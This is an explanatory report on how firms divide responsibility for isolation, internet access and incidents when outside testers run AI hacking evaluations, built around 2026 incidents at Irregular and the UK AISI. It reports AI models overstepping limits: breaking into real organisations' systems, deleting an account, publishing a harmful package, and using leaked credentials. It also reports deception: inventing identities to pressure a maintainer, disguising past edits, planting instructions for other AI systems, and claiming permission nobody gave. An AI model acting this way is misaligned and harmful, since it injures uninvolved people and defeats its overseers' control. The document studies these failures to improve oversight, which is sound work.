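# Overseeing outside AI testers and suppliers: who controls isolation, internet access and incidents

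## Testers, suppliers and regulated firms: who does what

Companies that train or use artificial intelligence often hire outside organisations to test it, and some of these tests ask an AI system to break into computers. The targets should be mock-ups, but in 2026 several AI models broke into real computers whose owners had no part in the tests. In some cases this happened because machines at Irregular, an outside testing company, had an unintended internet connection. Half a dozen organisations may each run part of a test, so it is easier to settle before the test than afterwards who must keep the AI system away from real computers, and who must stop it, investigate and warn the owners if it reaches them.

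A developer is a company that trains an AI model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta. An external tester is an outside organisation that builds or runs the tests. A regulated firm, such as a bank or insurer, has legal duties to a supervisor. A developer is also a regulated firm if it falls under a frontier AI law. "Supplier" is the broadest term and covers any outside company that provides a model, software, hosting, testing or staff, so an external tester is also a supplier. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) use that word for the tester.

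### Why firms use outside testers

The usual argument for using outside testers is that they are independent. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) argue that the pace and commercial pressure of AI development can leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots. They cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which gives outside assessors three jobs: confirming that a developer's own tests are sound, testing its safety claims by independent methods, and adding skills or staff that the developer lacks.

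An outside tester's skill matters as much as its independence. Apollo Research looks for AI systems that covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend, METR measures how far an AI system can carry out substantial tasks, and Irregular specialises in hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that partners supply test environments "more diverse than we could build alone". Few outside groups, however, had the computing infrastructure to repeat OpenAI's experiment on how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become after hostile retraining, so OpenAI asked external experts to review its method instead.

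Testers are also only partly independent. OpenAI pays most of its testers (some decline the money), binds them to confidentiality, and reviews what they write before they publish, although it says payment never depends on the result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that external testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes at least thousands of simulated attacks before a release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. That presumably leaves little time to recheck a network between runs.

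### Why the safeguards come off

Developers normally release a model with safeguards against misuse, such as filters, monitors and systems that block requests for things like working attack code. They often switch these off for a hacking test because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it, as OpenAI points out in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A test with the safeguards on can therefore understate what the model can do. Tests of the safeguards themselves have to leave them on.

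Hacking tests come in two common forms, which testers often combine. In a capture-the-flag test, the model must find hidden information on a target machine, usually by any method that works. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for such exercises. Both reward persistence and unusual ways around obstacles, which testers want to measure but do not want directed at other people's servers.

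When the filters are off, third parties are still protected by the model's safety training, any limits the prompt may set, and isolation, which means the technical limits that keep a system under test from reaching anything outside the test. Safety training is weak protection. The Anthropic models that attacked real organisations had their normal safety training, and most of them carried on after meeting signs that the targets were real. Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), warns in *Securing AI testing environments* against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Protection therefore depends mostly on isolation. Anthropic wrote that testing without the release safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it conceded that it had largely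 relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Relying on a single layer of protection is risky when a tester makes many runs. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a tester who made 10,000 independent runs would have about a 63% chance of at least one incident.

Turning the misuse filters back on would help protect outsiders, but it would spoil the measurement because the filters block authorised attacks too. A partial solution is to use a monitor configured with the systems and actions the test authorises. It can let the model attack the mock-up and stop only what falls outside that scope. Anthropic now asks its external testers to run such monitors. They are hard to build, since Irregular reports that existing tools also flag most of a model's legitimate attacks.

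### The chain of parties

The regulated firm wants to know whether an AI system is safe to release or use. The developer supplies the model and, unless it is itself the firm commissioning the test, may have no contract with the tester. The external tester designs and runs the attacks, often on a hosting company's machines. A hosting company that works for the tester is a subcontractor, the term for any company a supplier uses to deliver part of its service, and it may have subcontractors of its own. Open-source components are publicly licensed software that a firm or supplier builds into its own system. The people who write them often have no contract with any of the other parties and may not know that the test exists.

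OpenAI, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, wants governments to require developers, the services that host models, the organisations that deploy them and users each to secure the systems they control. This seems right as a default, but it works less well where one party's responsibilities meet another's. A tester may assume that the hosting company blocks internet traffic unless someone asks for it, while the hosting company assumes that its customers set their own rules. Each has secured what it thinks it controls, yet the connection is open. Anthropic attributed its own open connection to a "misunderstanding" with its testing partner.

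The standard remedy is to put the division of responsibilities in writing. One control in ASD's *Cyber supply chain risk management* calls for suppliers and customers to share a documented model of who is responsible for which part of security. Hurel and colleagues do something similar for AI testing, assigning each security measure to the developer, the tester or both. Measures assigned to both may be missed, because each party can reasonably expect the other to have done the work unless someone writes down who does which part.

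### Three decisions that people run together

Configuring isolation is engineering work that involves setting the network rules, deciding which machines can connect to each other, and keeping live passwords out of the test environment. A second person can then check whether the test machine can reach the internet.

Approving outbound access, the ability of a system under test to contact the internet or other networks, is a judgement about risk. Some tests have a case for it, because real attackers use the internet. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one such test. AISI deliberately gave AI agents internet access so that they could download tools, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent used that access to act against real people or organisations. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not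 revisit that judgement quickly enough. Having a second engineer check the firewall would not have helped, because the access was intentional. At Irregular, the developer had told its models they had no internet access, but the machines did have it. Nobody knew the connection was open, so a stricter approval process would not have closed it.

The incident owner is the named person or body with the authority to stop the activity, investigate it and notify others. AISI had built the test, run it and detected the problem, so it could halt every run within an hour of the alert and notify GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity had taken place. In a commercial test, these powers are split between organisations. The developer can cut off the model, the tester can shut down the machines, and the hosting company may hold the network logs.

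The owner also needs to know what counts as an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set, whether or not an outsider is harmed. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The owner's work can therefore begin well before an outsider's computer is involved.

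After incidents at two of its outside testers, OpenAI (2026) committed to reviewing how it agrees on scope, how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and when a test must stop. Lowering safeguards and allowing internet access are separate requests, but each makes the other more dangerous, so whoever approves one should know about the other.

### Doing a task and answering for it

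The engineer at the tester who sets a network rule is not necessarily the person accountable if the rule is wrong. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* tells organisations to name, in writing, who is accountable for testing their AI systems and for overseeing what third parties do with AI, including contractors and outside providers. The accountable person need not be able to configure a firewall, but they do need to know that somebody competent has configured it and somebody else has checked it. They also need the power to delay the test until both have happened.

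A firm can delegate a task by contract, but the law determines how far it can also transfer responsibility for that task, and often limits this for regulated firms. Public statements after an incident are a poor guide to who is legally responsible. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a commitment about repairs, in the spirit of a review that avoids assigning blame, and it leaves open who would owe compensation. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, for the news site The Record, that significant questions of liability and disclosure were still unanswered in August.

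### A developer before release, a bank before deployment

Who holds the controls depends on whether a model or a system is being tested. A developer that hires a tester before release is usually testing the trained model itself, while a bank tests a system, which is a model built into a particular application with its own data, filters and users.

Before release, the developer decides whether to lower the safeguards and which testers get the model. It knows more than anyone about what the model can do, so it is best placed to tell the tester how strong the isolation must be. It can also withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Frontier AI rules set its legal duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Apollo Research (2026) names the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the frameworks whose aims could suffer if outsiders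 cannot test models rigorously.

A bank that buys an AI system generally gets it with the developer's safeguards on, and wants them on during testing to see how the product will behave with customers. Its risk comes from the account records, payments and email it has connected to the system. The bank therefore has to know what the system can reach, set the scope of the test, and keep real customers' data out of the test. It answers to a financial supervisor, in the EU under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs technology risk in financial firms. ASD (2026) advises organisations that deploy AI agents to test them against attacks regularly, check third-party tools before use and isolate the agents, but a bank in Europe has no obligation to follow this advice.

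The rules that developers wrote for their testers after the 2026 incidents mostly don't apply to a bank, so it has to write its own terms. Anthropic's practices cover partners who run hacking tests on models with reduced safeguards, and expressly exempt customers who use the safeguarded models. The US law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests a term requiring notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment and reach the client's, even if the client has no contract with that vendor.

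### An invented example: the bank's customer-service agent

Suppose a bank in the EU plans to let an AI agent answer customers. The agent uses a developer's model, which runs on the developer's servers, and it can look up accounts, open complaints and send email. Before launch, the bank hires an external tester to attack the agent, for instance by trying to make it reveal another customer's balance. The tester rents machines from a cloud company, which is its subcontractor, and loads them with a copy of the agent, made-up customer records and an open-source test program that generates the attacks. The program downloads some of its parts from a package registry, a public store of software components, when it starts.

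| Party | In the example | What it can do if the test goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated firm | The bank | Postpone the launch; tell its supervisor and its customers |
| Developer | The company whose model the agent uses | Cut off the model; change its safeguards |
| External tester | The company that runs the attacks | Stop the test program; read the full record of each attack |
| Subcontractor | The cloud company | Disconnect the machines; preserve its network logs |
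| Open-source authors | The people who maintain the test program | Publish a corrected version |
| Stranger | Anyone the test reaches by accident | Report what happened, if they can find out whom to tell |

This test can affect outsiders even though the safeguards are on and nobody has asked an AI system to break into a server. If the copied agent keeps a working email connection, a successful attack may send a message to a real person outside the test. The tester can't simply cut the machines off from the internet, because the agent has to call the developer's model throughout the test and the program has to download its components at the start.

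The US definition of a control incident would probably not cover that stray email either, because NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action that results from an adversary's hidden instructions as instructed, and the tester is playing the adversary. Under that definition alone, the bank's message to a stranger would not count as an incident, so no one would be responsible for handling it as one.

The first draft of the contract between the bank and the tester sets the price, the dates and the permitted attacks. It has no terms covering who sets the network rules on the cloud company's machines, who may allow exceptions to them, or whom the cloud company should call if there is an incident at night.

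## Who configures isolation and who checks it

Machines have network settings even when the contract doesn't specify any. In the invented example, the tester's engineers have to get the cloud company's machines running, so they will either choose settings or keep the cloud company's defaults. The bank has to assign someone to check whether those settings keep its agent away from strangers.

Configuring isolation means setting the network's limits. Verifying it means checking whether those limits hold, ideally by trying to connect to outside systems from inside the test environment before the AI system starts. Assuming it means going ahead as if the limits hold, because the test plan calls for them or because another company usually handles them.

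People can easily assume that a test is isolated without realizing they're assuming it, because a missing block causes no trouble at first. If the bank's agent can't reach the developer's model, the test fails at once and an engineer fixes the connection. But the test runs normally if the agent can reach the rest of the internet as well as the model. Reading the settings helps, but mainly shows what the engineer intended. Trying to load an outside web page from each test machine shows what the network actually allows.

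### What Anthropic found in its records

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude, its AI model, had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. In six runs, all involving Irregular's test environment, Claude had reached the internet and then broken into an outside organisation's real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents and three organisations.

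All six runs were capture-the-flag tests. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but machines it was using did have access. Irregular had built the environment those machines belonged to, so Anthropic was relying on Irregular's network being offline, and it presented that assumption to the model as fact.

In the incident with four runs, Claude mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target. In another, an unreleased research model that could not reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others online and broke into one company's application. In the third, a model published a harmful software package that outsiders' computers then installed.

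In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, also in a test that Irregular had built. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It then entered a machine belonging to a third party, where it collected login details and read one person's personal information. The July review had missed this run because Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the relevant records, and the search overlooked a set of tests that turned out to have internet access.

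It then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, though there may have been milder ones. Checking in January whether each test machine could reach an outside address would have taken much less work.

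### The invented company that had a real website

The incident with four runs began with a fictional company that had the same name as a little-known domain. Irregular had designed a scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data. Its engineers made up the company's name and, as usual, checked whether any real business or website was using it, but they missed the domain.

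The models' instructions contained the invented name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed with those addresses. In a handful, they targeted the real domain without being told to. Anthropic found that none of the prompts in its four incidents specified which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could search.

In one of these runs, which Anthropic described in detail, Claude took about 1,800 actions attacking the simulated target without finding what it needed. It then looked for anything else belonging to the target company and found the real one, whose website it could reach because the connection was open. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account.

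A better name check would have helped here, but not in Anthropic's other three incidents, where the models attacked organisations that had no connection with the exercise, by name or otherwise. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI reported a similar sequence of events. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it. When OpenAI published its statement, Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's data, but its audit was still under way.

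Meta blamed Irregular more directly, with a spokesperson saying "a misconfiguration by Irregular" gave one of Meta's models internet access, as quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The model, Muse Spark 1.1, took information from a website and changed its database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

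Google's incidents became public last, in September. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), published by the news site Axios, reports that Irregular was running the test. An Irregular spokesperson confirmed that the cause was the same set of security issues as at the other developers. Google's model, Gemini, was also looking for information held by a fictional company with a real company's name. Irregular said that Gemini was not supposed to be able to get online. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that, according to Google, the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that the incidents did no damage.

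| Developer | When the tests ran | What its models entered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and others from April | Systems of three organisations, plus a third party's machine in January |
| Google | May 2026 | Systems of three companies |
| Meta | Early July 2026 | One outside organisation's website |
| OpenAI | Some time before the end of July 2026 | One website |

These figures cannot be added up to get the total number of victims, because models from different developers attacked the same domain. Irregular wrote that the incident with the matching name involved several of its customers. Anthropic also found that the real company's user list already contained accounts with names like "ctf" (short for capture-the-flag) before Claude got there. It suspects other AI systems had left them.

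OpenAI's best-known incident of the summer does not belong in the table. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) presented this as one of the cases at Irregular, but OpenAI and Martin both say it was separate. Irregular's tests were missing the barrier, so a check for open connections would have caught the problem. The same check might well have passed OpenAI's environment, which had a barrier that the models defeated through a weakness nobody knew about.

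### Comparing the accounts

Anthropic wrote that neither company had known about the open connection before the July review. It blamed a misunderstanding, which implies that the two companies believed different things about the network, but it did not say what each believed. Sabin reports a possible explanation from an unnamed source, who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, leaving it unclear how each side expected the "typically internet-enabled evaluations" to run. If that is right, Irregular's tests usually had some internet access, and a developer that wanted none had to make sure Irregular switched it off.

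Other statements fit this less well. OpenAI wrote that its tests were meant to be isolated from the internet, and Irregular said the same of Google's. In its own post, Irregular called the access unintentional but also argued that controlled internet access is "at times critical" for realistic tests. These statements could all be true if some of Irregular's tests needed a connection, others did not, and settings meant for one kind were used for the other. None of the companies has confirmed this.

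Irregular's post uses "human oversight", meaning a slip, to explain only why the invented name matched a real domain. CyberScoop's headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, applies the phrase too broadly, to the incidents as a whole. The post has several sentences on how the name check went wrong and almost nothing on how the connection came to be open, although the connection did more of the harm.

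Irregular has also insisted that there was only one underlying issue. It told Martin that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and its post traces the issue to a single test scenario. That explanation doesn't quite fit what Anthropic wrote, which was that its first three incidents came from three different scenarios and the January one from another challenge in the same environment. A single scenario can explain the matching name, but the open connection must have affected several scenarios. Irregular also said it had timed its August post to follow public statements from all the customers concerned, but Google's came only in September.

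According to EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a London conference on 3 November that the tests had run without configured isolation controls. He mentioned time pressure and said that Irregular had corrected the problem the same day. His account differs from the "misconfiguration" that OpenAI and Meta described, which suggests that somebody set the controls incorrectly, a mistake that a colleague checking them might overlook. Missing controls are much easier to spot, so if Lahav is right, most likely nobody checked these tests at all. The same-day repair also suggests that the problem was harder to notice than to fix.

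Lahav's account still leaves open who should have noticed. Irregular built the environment, so it was the natural party to configure isolation, but that does not mean it alone had agreed to verify it. In their statements, the companies do not say who was responsible for confirming, before a run, that the machines could not reach the internet. They also do not say whether anyone ran such a check and got a wrong result, or whether a developer ever asked to see the result of one. Anthropic came closest when it listed measures that could have prevented the incidents, beginning with careful validation of every internet path before the tests. It wrote that both it and Irregular could have taken such measures, but not that either had promised to.

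### Short deadlines and rare failures

Irregular's working conditions help explain why the connection stayed open. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to test the model awaiting release and at least one other for comparison, with settings that vary between experiments. The company had 50 employees in September, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A 34-hour run would take up 47% of a 72-hour turnaround, or 71% of a 48-hour one, before anyone had read its record.

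Watching the models would not have revealed the problem quickly either. The incidents at Irregular occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run and often after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's July figures work out at about 1 run in 23,500, although its total may include tests that other companies built. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 300 randomly chosen runs in full would have about a 3% chance of coming across an incident.

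However, these rates measure how often a model attacked a stranger, and we can infer little from them about how often the connection was open. A model that found its target in the usual way had no need to try the internet. Many of the harmless runs may have had the same open connection, and a network check could have found it in any of them.

Anthropic's September assessment gives some indication of how long such a check was missing. The model in the January incident got out through the same route that the research model used later, and the earliest incident Anthropic reported in July dates from April. The route was therefore open in January and again, or still, in April or later. Unless somebody closed and reopened it in between, a single test of the route during those months would have exposed it.

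The check would have had to cover more than the machine on which the model started. In the case of the matching name, that machine was directly connected to the internet. In other cases, Anthropic found the problem on machines that Claude reached during the exercise, so an engineer who tested only the starting machine could have truthfully reported that it was offline.

Experts disagreed about how much to blame Irregular for missing all this. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called blocking internet access during a test a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, another company that tests AI models, was more forgiving and suspected that the field needs new best practices. Fredrikson's point fits the Hugging Face case, where the models got past an existing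 barrier. Mittelsteadt seems closer to right about the tests at Irregular, and Irregular more or less agrees, since it believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind. Time pressure is a good reason to automate the isolation check rather than skip it, so that a test cannot start while a machine can reach outside the test environment.

### Operational failure or model misconduct

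There are two explanations for what happened once the connection was open. The first is that the failure was operational. People told the models they were in a simulation, instructed them to attack, and then gave them a route to real targets, so the models did what the exercise required. Anthropic leaned towards this explanation in July. Irregular took a similar view of the incident with the matching name. It thought the incident showed nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site lacked several common protections and most advanced models could easily have entered it. Google does not regard its own incidents as misalignment, the term for an AI system behaving in ways its makers did not intend.

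The second explanation is that the models also behaved badly. A careful human tester who found a live company's customer records would stop and ask, even knowing that realistic exercises contain realistic websites, but most of the models did not.

Anthropic moved towards this second view in its September assessment, based on experiments. In one, researchers showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the information the model had received during the incident with the harmful package, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in its written reasoning after only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently tell the difference, but hardly ever did so once it was deep in the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, which it defines as a willingness to keep pursuing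 a task even when this could cause harm.

In another experiment, researchers made small changes to moments from Claude Opus 4.7's attack on the company with the matching name, replayed them, and counted how often the model still acted against the real site.

| Change to the replay | Share of replays in which the model acted against the site |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | About 67% |
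| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A note from the test's operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already identified it as real. The model behaved as though a reachable company with the right name must have agreed to take part. When researchers asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when they pressed it on who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

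This result counts against both the model and the people who set up the test. The model should have raised the question of permission on its own, and almost never did. The people who set up the test should have stated the scope in the prompt, which might have prevented the attack. But that alone would not have been a dependable safeguard. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before its next move, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

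The experiments also weaken the more reassuring evidence from July. Anthropic had pointed out that its research model stopped by itself after realising that a target was real. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped by luck. Google's model stopped in three incidents, but these are also little evidence of how often a model would stop. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president for security, said that the incidents show the importance of training AI models "to behave responsibly", as i24NEWS's *Google Says Gemini Accessed External Companies’ Systems During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported. Her statement seems slightly inconsistent with the view that behaviour was not the problem.

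Anthropic now holds that both explanations are partly right. It calls the configuration error the immediate cause, and says that the error "exposed a second failure" in how its models behaved. It also withdrew its July claims about what Claude had believed, because they relied on what Claude wrote about itself. Replays are imperfect evidence, since edited records and simulated responses can change how a model acts, and Anthropic was assessing its own products. But Anthropic published evidence against its own models when it could have left the blame with its supplier, which makes its September view more credible than its July one. The September view also fits the evidence better.

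### Who could have prevented it

Most of the responsibility falls on whoever had to configure and verify the network if the failure was purely operational, and on the developers that trained the models if it was purely misconduct by the models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that four companies losing control of four models would be a story about what AI can do, while one badly configured test environment is a story about managing suppliers. Irregular's confirmation that the cases share a cause favours the second story, but it does not clear the developers, who were supposed to be managing the supplier.

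In an August letter, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) made a similar point about Meta. It accepted that the misconfiguration was Irregular's, but questioned whether Meta's own containment and detection of unusual activity were adequate, and asked how Meta decides to authorise tests with reduced safeguards. Whoever ran the network, Meta could have known that its model was going into a hacking test with fewer safeguards than usual, and could have asked for proof that the network was closed.

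The January incident is the clearest case of mixed responsibility. After making its target unreachable, Claude recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end the test with a command meant for that purpose. The command failed because of a configuration error in Anthropic's testing software. Claude tried to give up seven more times before the session ended, and in the meantime it entered the third party's machine. Irregular had built the environment with the open connection, Anthropic was responsible for the broken command, and a model Anthropic had trained decided to attack a stranger's machine. A later experiment suggests that the broken command mattered. When researchers gave the research model a working way to abandon an impossible task, the model always used it within four turns of discovering that its original target was down.

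Engineers at either company could therefore have prevented these incidents on their own. Irregular's could have closed the connection. Anthropic's could have tested it before the first run, put the scope into the prompt, or made sure that the stop command worked. When any one of several precautions would have been enough, one company's failure is a weak excuse for the other's. A tester would be wrong to defend an open network by arguing that the model should have behaved better, as would a developer who defended a reckless model by blaming the network.

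In the bank example, it is sensible for the tester to configure isolation and for someone outside the tester's team to verify it. An engineer who forgot a rule is likely to forget to test for it. The tester also has a deadline, while the bank has the authority to postpone the test. Because the bank cannot retrain the developer's model, the network is the part of the problem it can do most about. The bank's own security engineer should try to connect to systems outside the test network from every machine in the test, including those the agent is only meant to attack. This check should happen before the first run and again whenever somebody changes the network.

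## Who approves internet access, and on what terms

The agent has to reach the developer's model, so the bank's engineer can't block all outbound traffic from the test network. Someone has to decide which connections stay open before the engineer can check that the rest are closed.

An engineer who finds a connection left open by mistake, like Irregular's, knows to close it. If somebody opened the connection on purpose, its safety depends on why they opened it and what limits they set.

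Permission to connect covers which outside systems a machine may contact. Permission to act covers what the AI system may do there, such as reading a page, registering an account or writing to a stranger. Firewalls are good at enforcing permission to connect because every request carries an address, but they are much worse at enforcing permission to act, since downloading a program from a website and posting a false message on it can look nearly identical to a firewall. In July 2026 AISI gave the models it was testing very broad permission to connect and told them little about what they were allowed to do once connected.

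### The tests of 25 to 28 July

AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 runs in total, to compare a range it already used with a new one. According to OpenAI, each agent was told to act as a security expert, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final piece of hidden information. The developers' misuse filters were off. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's.

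The prompt listed the simulated networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. AISI meant the edge of the simulated network to be the boundary, but it did not tell the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, most of which was on neither list. A human professional would probably have taken the omission as a prohibition. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an agent with a broad enough goal and real-world access can find and exploit ambiguities in the rules.

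In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not approved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to the company's Claude Mythos 5 model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

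These percentages are rough at best. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents picked up accounts and material an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The bottom row also doesn't rule out trouble from the other five models. If each of their runs had a 5% chance of trouble, all 44 would still have been clean about one time in ten.

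In the most serious episode, the agent tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The agent had searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and apparently mistook the project for part of that exercise, according to extracts from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). When someone objected publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

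GPT-5.6 Sol took two less dramatic actions. In one, it used a login credential that another developer's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for the simulated target, but the set-up did not work. AISI still counted both actions as unsanctioned, because the task did not require them and they involved real accounts and services outside the range.

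### Causes and harm

AISI found several causes. The task was hard, and mistakes in some prompts led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without leaving the intended scope. But the agent also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also assumed that models trained to behave as their makers intend would not need an explicit rule against deceiving strangers online.

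There was already some reason to doubt that assumption. On 21 July, four days before the tests began, AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. This suggested that a model stuck on a hard task would try methods its testers had not intended, though cheating in an exercise is very different from deceiving a real person.

Detection was also late. The evaluation itself was not monitored as it ran, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff acted quickly after the alert, but the timeline Willison reproduced for the most serious episode covers 34.5 hours.

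AISI's investigation found that no real-world harm resulted, although some actions had limited effects. The project's maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent then briefly had access to that environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. Its finding also seems to leave out a smaller burden, the time strangers spent reading, arguing about and clearing up what the agents had left.

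AISI protected its own systems better than it protected outsiders. It ran the agents in virtual machines, separated from the rest of its infrastructure, and no agent tried to break out. But the virtual machines did not protect people the agents could reach over the internet, such as software maintainers. Irregular observes that few tools exist for protecting outsiders from an AI system that an organisation runs itself.

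Later experiments give an approver little reason to rely on the model's judgement instead. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

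A written prohibition in the prompt is still useful, because it removes an ambiguity and takes little effort to add. But AISI (2026) has since said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. On that view, network controls must provide most of the protection, and the prompt is a useful addition.

### For and against a live connection

The argument for live internet access is that it makes tests more realistic. Real attackers search the internet, read documentation and download tools, so a model tested without those resources may fail at something it could easily do for a criminal. Irregular argues that threat scenarios are less realistic without controlled access, which defeats the purpose of testing for misuse before release. The argument is also partly about protecting the public, because a developer whose tests understate what a model can do may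 release it with safeguards that are too weak.

AISI also learned from the incident, writing that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. However, much of this can be studied without exposing anyone to those risks. By 28 September AISI had a simulated test of the same kind of attack on software suppliers, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attempts more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Models may behave differently when they think the victims aren't real, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence anyway, partly because the models' reasons for believing in the simulation are so poor.

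The people at risk never agreed to take part. Willison was most surprised that AISI had put no limits on the agents' network access. Given that and the missing filters, he found attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". AISI evidently knew how to impose such limits, because it says it was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

Models also seem much more likely to misuse an internet connection they have been given than one they find by accident. Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 1 in 12 of AISI's runs, where they had internet access as a tool, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, where models were told in the prompt that they were offline. The models, tasks and definitions also differed, so the ratio itself means little.

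Live internet access can also make test results less reliable, so the decision involves more than trading safety for realism. An agent that finds material another agent left online is no longer attempting the same challenge. Websites change between runs, so a later tester can't repeat the experiment exactly. If the model searches for the answer instead of working it out, a high score may be weak evidence of hacking skill.

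How much access a test needs depends on what the access is for. AISI's reason was that agents had to download tools. That justifies fetching files from a few places, but not registering accounts or emailing people. The realism argument is reasonable, but it supports far less access than the open connection AISI provided. Neither AISI's summary of the incident nor Irregular's post gives a figure for how much lower the models would have scored without live access, so it is hard to know how much less realistic the test would have been with a tighter connection.

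### Partial access and its price

Testers have several options between an open connection and none.

| Arrangement | What it costs in realism | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies of tools and web pages, with no live connection | The model can't fetch anything the tester failed to foresee, and the copies go out of date | Little, provided the isolation holds |
| A short list of permitted destinations | The model can't search widely or switch to another source | The model misuses a site on the list |
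| A relay that fetches pages but refuses logins, forms and uploads | The model can't use services that need an account | A request for a page can itself carry information out |
| Simulated websites and people | They take work to build, and the model may notice that they are fake | Mostly errors in the results |
| Open internet with a monitor that can block actions | Very little | The monitor misses something or reacts too late |

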